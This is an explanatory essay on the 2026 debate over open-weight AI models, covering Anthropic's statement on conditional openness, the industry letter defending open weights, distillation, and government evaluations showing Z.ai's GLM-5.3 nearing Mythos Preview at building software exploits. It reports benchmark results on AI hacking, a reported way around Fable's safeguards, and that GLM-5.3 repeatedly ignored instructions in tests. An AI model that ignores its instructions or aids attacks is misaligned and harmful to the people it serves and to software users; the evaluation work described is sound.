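One reader without a background in AI found the whole discussion self-serving, since AI companies and employees who own shares benefit if people believe open models are deadly. The reader compared it to earlier government attempts to restrict encryption. The comparison fits Greenblatt's essay poorly, because he argues against campaigning for the restriction that would help those companies.

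### Whether safety researchers use the largest models

The most damaging objection in the comments concerned the benefit to safety research. One commenter had looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, then among the strongest open models, and found very little. Researchers were instead using models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, including a "distilled" version of R1, a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. If small models provide most of the benefit, developers could publish those and keep the largest ones private. Small models would also take longer to become dangerous, and developers could remove biology from these models' training data without losing many customers.

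In reply, one commenter accepted that further open releases might matter very little for safety research, but pointed out that researchers did use Llama models with 70 billion parameters and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones. Another commenter expected large models to become more useful as the software for studying them improved.

Some evidence supports this. The study *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026) covered gpt-oss-120b and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, but used distilled versions of DeepSeek R1. In October 2026, Lambert gave an AI safety class a list of the main open-weight models used for research, which included several generations of Llama and Qwen but no DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM. His list covers AI research in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety work. Government testers and RAND do evaluate the largest open models, but much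 of that work only requires sending a model tasks and recording its answers, which a closed model also allows.

Cost is probably one reason. Gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80 GB chip. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it would need at least nine such chips just to hold its weights, even at one byte each. Experiments that retrain the model or record its internal activity need more chips.

Researchers have therefore moved to somewhat larger models since Greenblatt wrote, but there is still little sign that they rely on the very largest. This is a problem for his argument because conditional openness already allows them to use models below the threshold. OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b to be one of these. To justify the deaths he expects, a model above the threshold has to allow safety research that people could not do with the models they already have. For instance, it might show forms of deception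 that weaker models cannot. If the threshold stays fixed, the permitted open models will also become less like the systems researchers most need to understand, which would strengthen Greenblatt's case over time.

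## Anthropic's July 2026 statement and the industry letter it did not sign

Greenblatt advised safety advocates not to campaign against open models, partly because they would lose allies by doing so. In July 2026 Anthropic was on the unpopular side of such a fight, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not want a ban. US officials were considering limits on Chinese open models, and most of the large American technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights. Instead of signing, Amodei published a statement endorsing open models that lack dangerous capabilities, though critics suspected that the endorsement meant very little.

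### Kimi K3 and the threatened restrictions

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) called the largest open-weight language model available. It performed almost as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July so that others could run the model.

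On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government wanted to restrict such models and had tried before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left. One source said that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

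That week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

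A rule for cloud companies would have affected far more people than it seems. Anyone may download K3, but most people who want to use it need a company to run it for them because the model is so large. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each.

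### The letter of 24 July

Twenty-five organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. OpenAI and Google joined that weekend. Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's largest investor, also signed. Anthropic is not among the more than 250 names on the letter's August version.

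The signers argued that open weights strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on a single provider, and let small firms and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers have and that outside researchers can find and fix problems in a model they can examine.

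The industry letter asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" allows for later restrictions, but the letter did not say what would justify them or whether any model could be too dangerous to publish.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Economists use that term for something that is hard to keep people from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Model weights fit the description well, since a copy costs almost nothing.

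He then argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not make anyone safer. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Such a government would not need to publish its weights. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

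He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But he argues that banning American companies from using the models would not reduce these dangers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

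This is a good argument against the measure officials were discussing, which concerned who may use a model. It does not apply to a rule on who may publish models, because if a government could stop the release of a dangerous model's weights, attackers would not get them either. Amodei's own proposals include something close to such a rule.

He supports three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei expects this to keep China from building stronger models than America's, and to slow the development of dangerous models beyond the reach of US law.
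- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** He wants government policy to deter Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.
- **Mandatory safety testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher is closed, the developer can see only its answers, so the developer sends it many tasks, such as programming problems, records the replies, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student gains some of the teacher's skill without its developer repeating all the expensive training behind those answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, as DeepSeek did to make its small versions of R1.

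Amodei says distillation needs much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it partly undoes the effect of chip controls. He thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. Anthropic closes accounts that it catches distilling its models. According to PPC Land, the company concedes in a footnote to his post that it often identifies them only after a lot of distillation has taken place, and that the operators use large numbers of fake accounts.

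People disagree about how much K3 owes to distillation. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites two sceptics. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert believes people overstate its effect in general. If they are right, a successful crackdown would slow Chinese developers less than Amodei hopes.

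Distillation is a separate issue from openness. A company can distil a rival's model and keep the result closed, or publish the weights of a model it trained without distillation. The Trump administration distinguished between kinds of distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios praised distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models and condemned covert, industrial-scale operations. The letter's signers also distinguished ordinary distillation from unlawful copying, for which they wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei endorsed that wording.

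Even so, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates of open models fear a campaign against distillation could lead to restrictions on models whose developers never used it. The fear seems reasonable. Most open-weight developers keep their training data private, so an honest one would find it hard to prove that the data contained no outputs from Claude.

### Where Amodei and the signers disagree

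Amodei agrees with the signers that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. A defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

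The signers were thinking of cybersecurity, and that month's attack on Hugging Face supports their position. After closed models blocked its questions, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Uren reports that the model helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Both examples could be right, since one concerns hacking and the other biology. But they are little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the same model may be good at both.

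Amodei wants to settle such questions by testing models before release. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone attack a network or grow a virus, but whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on things outside the model, such as how fast hospitals install software updates and how many laboratories can make vaccines. Two people could therefore accept every test result for a model and still disagree about releasing it.

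### How much the concession is worth

Amodei's post makes several points that open-weight developers could cite later. He rejected a ban on open models as a category, at a time when officials were seriously considering one for Chinese models, and he acknowledged that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition. He praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, from testing. He also wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier and whether anyone can reduce the risk. This would give open-weight developers a chance to show that their models are safe, and Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might help.

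Thezvi thought the post "about as good" as anything Anthropic could have published, and called its position entirely reasonable. Anton Leicht, whom thezvi quotes, thought the letter opposed an agenda that mostly did not exist. He thought nobody was trying to ban open source, but that no state would let people publish models that pose certain risks.

Others saw no concession. The software developer Xe Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that mandatory safety testing is "functionally a ban", because it would leave progress to the large companies that could get models through review. Iaso runs an open Qwen model at home for dull jobs such as summarising chat messages.

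Iaso's own model would almost certainly be safe from Amodei's proposal. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, even 100 trillion tokens of training data would come to

6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^14 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations

which is less than a fifth of the European threshold and less than a fiftieth of California's. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, proposed testing only for models above a compute threshold, though he gave no figure. Unless he wanted one far lower than lawmakers have used, hobbyists and most small firms could carry on as before.

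Iaso's objection is stronger in the case of a company that wants to publish a large open model. The July post gives no deadline for the tests and does not say who would pay for them.

Public goods also tend to be underfunded, because people can benefit from them without paying. The letter's signers wanted the government to invest in open models, and Hedlin has proposed spending tens of billions of dollars. Amodei praised open models below the dangerous capability threshold but offered nothing to help anyone build them, so in practice his support may amount to leaving them alone.

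### What would follow a failed test

The July post also leaves out what should happen when a model fails testing. Amodei had addressed this in the June essay, where he called for an independent tester to assess each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could "block or deter deployment". He compared this to aircraft certification by aviation authorities, and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short.

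Nobody can reverse the release of an open model, so the government would have to block it beforehand. Together, the two texts propose letting the government prohibit open releases above a certain level of danger. This is consistent with Amodei's denial, since he would not ban open models as a category, but it also means that his critics did not invent the threat. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, lists "open-source restrictions" as the first pillar of Amodei's programme because of this power, which someone who read only the July post could easily miss.

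He has since suggested that the government be able to block training as well as releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a December summary of an Axios report. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next.

Foreign models are a harder problem for Amodei. He says testing must be global to work, and hopes China will take part because it too has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons. Until it does, an American testing law would apply to American developers of open models but not to Moonshot. Washington could bar American companies from using untested Chinese models, a measure Amodei has called useless against attackers. Or it could allow them, in which case American open-weight developers would face testing requirements that their strongest competitors don't.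 Amodei doesn't say which he would prefer, and neither would please the letter's signatories.

The US government chose neither and, The Decoder reports, turned to making American models more competitive after the outcry from Silicon Valley. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House completed a framework in August for companies to submit powerful models before release. The framework explicitly stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

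### Which models it would protect, and for how long

One way to judge a promise like Amodei's is to ask which open models in use today it would protect, and for how long. He could have answered the first part by naming models he considers harmless, but he named none.

Small models such as Iaso's are clearly protected. gpt-oss-120b probably is too, because OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as it could and still judged it below the High threshold. It is unclear whether the largest Chinese models are protected. American and British government testers found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models, but that comparison doesn't show that K3 is below a dangerous threshold. GLM-5.2 is even less certain to be protected, because Hugging Face found it valuable for its skill at cybersecurity, one of the abilities that could disqualify a model.

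How long the protection lasts depends on the capability threshold, which Amodei has not specified. OpenAI's thresholds can be used as a substitute. Uren cites AISI's finding that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Adding that lag to the dates when OpenAI's models crossed each threshold gives a rough forecast of when open models will do the same.

| Possible line | OpenAI model treated as above it | Date | Open models would match it |
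|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology | ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| High in hacking | GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| Critical in hacking | Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

The forecast is crude. AISI measured the lag in hacking, and it may be longer in biology. OpenAI also rates some models High as a precaution, so an open model could match ChatGPT Agent and still pass a careful test. But if the threshold is near High, the best open models of late 2026 are probably already at or above it. If it is at Critical, they would not reach it until early 2027.

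Other estimates are similar. Thezvi expected that within a year of July 2026, open models would match Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also expected this within a year. Thezvi thinks nothing can make open models of that strength safe, whereas the Stimson Center's article opposes restrictions and treats the models' arrival as a reason to spend on better defences instead of on controlling access.

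OpenAI's High ratings for Luna suggest that small models will not stay below dangerous capability thresholds forever. As training methods improve, the models people run at home will approach those thresholds too.

However, a rule about new releases would leave the models already published below the line available, and they would not get worse at tasks such as summarising messages. Users would lose later improvements. That matters little to someone with a routine task, for whom Amodei's concession could stay useful for many years. It is much less useful to a security team, which has to keep up with attackers, or to a startup competing with products built on the best closed models.

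Uren reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on new open-weight models. Most of the capable ones come from China, so such controls could limit Americans' choice more than anything Amodei has proposed.

### The charge of concentrating power

The letter's signers warned that if a few closed models supply everyone, each becomes a single point of failure, and critical technology stays in the hands of a few providers. Events in June had shown how this could happen. After Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found it too complicated to block only foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* puts the interruption at nearly three weeks. A hospital running downloaded weights would have kept its access, because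 nobody can recall an open model. Amodei counts that as a danger, but it also protects users from decisions like this one.

Companies can also use their control over closed models in ways that are harder to see. The Stimson Center's article describes how Fable, at launch, switched users to a weaker model, without telling them, if their requests looked like distillation. Researchers called this an attempt to hold back open-source AI. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

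Open models below the dangerous capability threshold would reduce this dependence for much ordinary work. The signers themselves advise organisations to save frontier models for frontier problems and use efficient, specialised ones for everything else. If that is good advice, much of the economy could run on models that Amodei would not restrict.

But the signers want more than that. According to PPC Land, Huang wrote when he shared the letter, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." Conditional openness can't guarantee open frontier models once the frontier is dangerous. The ability to find flaws in other people's software, or to speed up research, would also bring most of the power. So Amodei's concession addresses much of the concern about prices and dependence on one supplier, but little of the concern about who controls the strongest systems.

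For those systems he relies on checks and balances. In the June essay he wrote that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He would let the government block models only over the four listed dangers, and would add protections against political favouritism. He also recommended that companies accept more outside accountability, citing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. His most interesting idea is that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. That would spread some of the benefit of powerful models without publishing their weights. But people would still depend on the companies that ran the models, and the proposal would not let them study or change the models themselves.

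### Who stands to gain

Much of the argument in July was about motives. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He calls Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, which Fortune (2026) explains as the charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow. Anthropic has a lot at stake, since investors valued it at $965 billion in May and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, also says that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

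Amodei answered that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". The New York Times reporting complicates this by describing OpenAI and Anthropic as pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, but both accounts can be true. Amodei openly supports two such restrictions, chip controls and action against distillation. Axios's source on the repeated proposals for a ban referred to leading companies "or their allies" and did not name Anthropic.

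His policies don't reveal his motives either way. The chip and distillation measures would weaken Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and large companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones. But the tests would also apply to Anthropic's own best models, and the pause he proposed in December would slow its research. He also wants to give the government more power over AI companies, even though the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after the company refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. A company interested only in protecting its market would probably not want more regulation from a government it was fighting in court.

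Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the signers had interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that he welcomed the pressure Chinese models put on prices. Thezvi describes the signers as commoditising their complements, which means making the things customers buy alongside your product as cheap as possible.

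This doesn't describe every signer. Mozilla and EleutherAI, for example, don't sell chips and had defended open models for years. Researchers outside the industry also had reasons to worry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be "a big problem" for research.

OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret. Before OpenAI signed, Dean Ball had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Forlini suggests that the company may have wanted to discourage the government from deciding which models it can offer. Signing did not commit OpenAI to publish anything, and its Preparedness Framework would keep it from releasing the weights of its best models. OpenAI and Anthropic follow much the same rule for dangerous models, although only OpenAI signed the letter.

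## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: open models with advanced hacking ability

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at attacking software as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to put on general sale in April because of its hacking ability. Amodei had endorsed open models without dangerous capabilities a month before Z.ai's release. Supporters of conditional openness had mostly argued about models that did not exist yet, but now anyone could download a model at or near the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

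### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one, for example to read private files or run the attacker's programs. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a working exploit, because writing one takes a separate skill that few people have.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. In its April announcement, the company warned that other models would soon gain the same ability, that it might reach people who had no commitment to using it safely, and that the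 fallout "could be severe".

Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 security fixes in version 150 of the Firefox browser, compared with 22 in version 148 from an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6.

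Anthropic wanted the restriction to give defenders a head start, and did not expect it to keep the ability away from attackers permanently. Its value therefore depended on how soon an open model caught up and what defenders did in the meantime.

### How AISI measured the lag

In July, AISI published its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, then looked for the earlier closed model that each one matched. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open model's.

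AISI used 70 short tasks that test skills such as finding vulnerabilities, working out how a program functions without its source code, and breaking encryption. The tasks range from ones suited to a technical person with no security training to ones that usually need deep expertise. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

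| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The published lag of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

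AISI puts less trust in the simulated networks, because it has only a few of them and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the persistence to follow a long plan. The networks also have no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-defended company.

The open models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Measuring how many months open models lag behind closed ones leaves out this price difference, which may let an attacker make up for a weaker model by making many more attempts.

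The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar result from Lyptus Research, which used a different method. Lyptus measured the length of the hacking tasks a model can handle by the time a person would need to do them. For the best models, that length had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones. These figures imply that the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. At the same rate of progress, the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found would mean tasks between 61% and 43% as long.

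AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Early press coverage rated GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier than AISI did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost, and that security researchers were worried.

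The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found a larger gap in hacking. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's shorter estimate of the lag. It thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly worse than the best American models.

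One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, became important in the later dispute. It uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Testers award up to 16 flags for each vulnerability, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the flags, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI turned off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests so that refusals would not lower their scores.

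American and British government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models. So at the end of July, someone who set the danger threshold at Mythos Preview's hacking ability still had little reason to object to any published model on those grounds.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but did not publish the weights. As Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, the company said it would release them in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. A small group of partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

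Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, so the restriction could protect the public only until then.

The company published the weights later in August, under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their best models for exploits. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open models with near state-of-the-art hacking skills.

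GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, but was better at hacking. This is more evidence against using a model's size to measure its danger.

GLM-5.3's training also poses a problem for worst-case testing. Z.ai told reporters that it had built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved its hacking by letting it practise for longer on more varied tasks. Much of what GLM-5.3 needed was therefore already public in June in GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found far weaker than Mythos Preview. To find out how good at hacking GLM-5.2 could become, an evaluator would have had to attempt similar training. OpenAI tried something like this with gpt-oss, but the model improved little. Few criminals could match Z.ai's effort, but a government or another AI company might.

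### How close GLM-5.3 came

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's restricted models at finding vulnerabilities but was worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Mythos 5 is newer and stronger than Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit tasks in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so GLM-5.3 gained less from the extra time.

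In its assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. It put the model about four months behind the American frontier (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

In Anthropic's own analysis, which followed on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model whose release the company had limited. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks chosen at random from an internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse.

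| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flags, CAISI's test | 21.4% | – | 57.2% | – |
| ExploitBench flags, Z.ai's test | – | 54.4% | – | 78.0% |
| Complete ExploitBench exploits, Anthropic's test | – | 12.2% | 13.7% | – |
| Full control of a program, Anthropic's test | 0% | 4% | 6% | – |

GLM-5.3's 54.4% and Mythos Preview's 57.2% are not directly comparable because the testers scored the flags differently. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the company combined everything the model achieved across three "revisions" of a task, which raises the score.

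Anthropic's comparison is fairer because one team tested both models. The difference of six exploits in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, and the difference is 1.5. The difference between 4% and 6% could also be chance, if each model had one try per task. These results can't show which model is better at building exploits, but they do show that GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos Preview and that GLM-5.2 is not.

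Anthropic also paired GLM-5.3 with a human expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the vulnerabilities to the browser's developer.

The company has an obvious interest in showing that a cheap rival is dangerous, but other testers broadly confirm the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex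 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

GLM-5.3 was somewhat further behind on broader measures of hacking ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored about as well on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, Epoch AI had found a lag of only four months in general ability (*Open-weight models*). So GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the ability that had worried Anthropic most, but not at everything an attacker has to do.

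### The time defenders had

Z.ai promised the weights about two weeks after 14 August, and Lambert lists them among that month's releases. If they came out on 28 August, the time since Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April was

23 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 28 = 143 days

or about 4.7 months. The last day of August would make it 146. Z.ai's delay accounts for 14 of those days, about a tenth of the total.

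This is near the short end of AISI's range, though AISI was careful not to apply that range to Mythos Preview. It is also an example of NTIA's "policymaking runway", although the White House's August framework left out open models.

Defenders did more with the time than officials did. But the organisations in Project Glasswing got most of the benefit directly, while everyone else had to wait for them to fix shared software. The partners also kept part of their lead when GLM-5.3 came out, because Anthropic was by then offering Mythos 5 to vetted organisations.

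Developers of open-source programs publish security fixes before most users receive the update, so attackers can study a fix to work out the vulnerability it corrects. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. In one of Anthropic's trials, an exploit for a publicly known vulnerability cost $20.40.

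Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched vulnerabilities would probably increase. If so, a programme that finds thousands of flaws helps organisations that update quickly and may temporarily endanger those that don't. A longer head start would help the slower organisations only if they used it to update faster.

### Nathan Lambert's doubts about the danger

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, published the essay *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview represented, and that there was little public evidence that anything had changed. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, he wrote, the world would probably have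 been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more security incidents and the danger would have grown faster, but it would not have become a different kind of problem.

He also thought that people who warned about open models had made a testable prediction. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives examples of these warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, predicted chaos, which Lambert calls a more reasonable warning.

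The argument has two weaknesses. First, a month or so after a release is little time for criminals to adopt a new tool and carry out an attack, and for investigators to explain it publicly. Lambert himself said the real answer would take years. Second, attacks are very hard to connect to an open model. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what people do with their closed models and publish reports about the attackers they catch, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no such record. Lambert noted that most known attacks using AI have been publicly attributed to closed models rather than open ones, but one would expect that even if attackers preferred open models.

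In August, before GLM-5.3 came out, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model take actions, so this finding does not establish which model the attackers used.

A rush of critical vulnerabilities followed in widely used software, including GitLab and the programming language PHP. Security workers called it "Black October". Reported break-ins also rose, including a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his essay but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. He said he should have given more credit to safety advocates who had described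 the danger reasonably.

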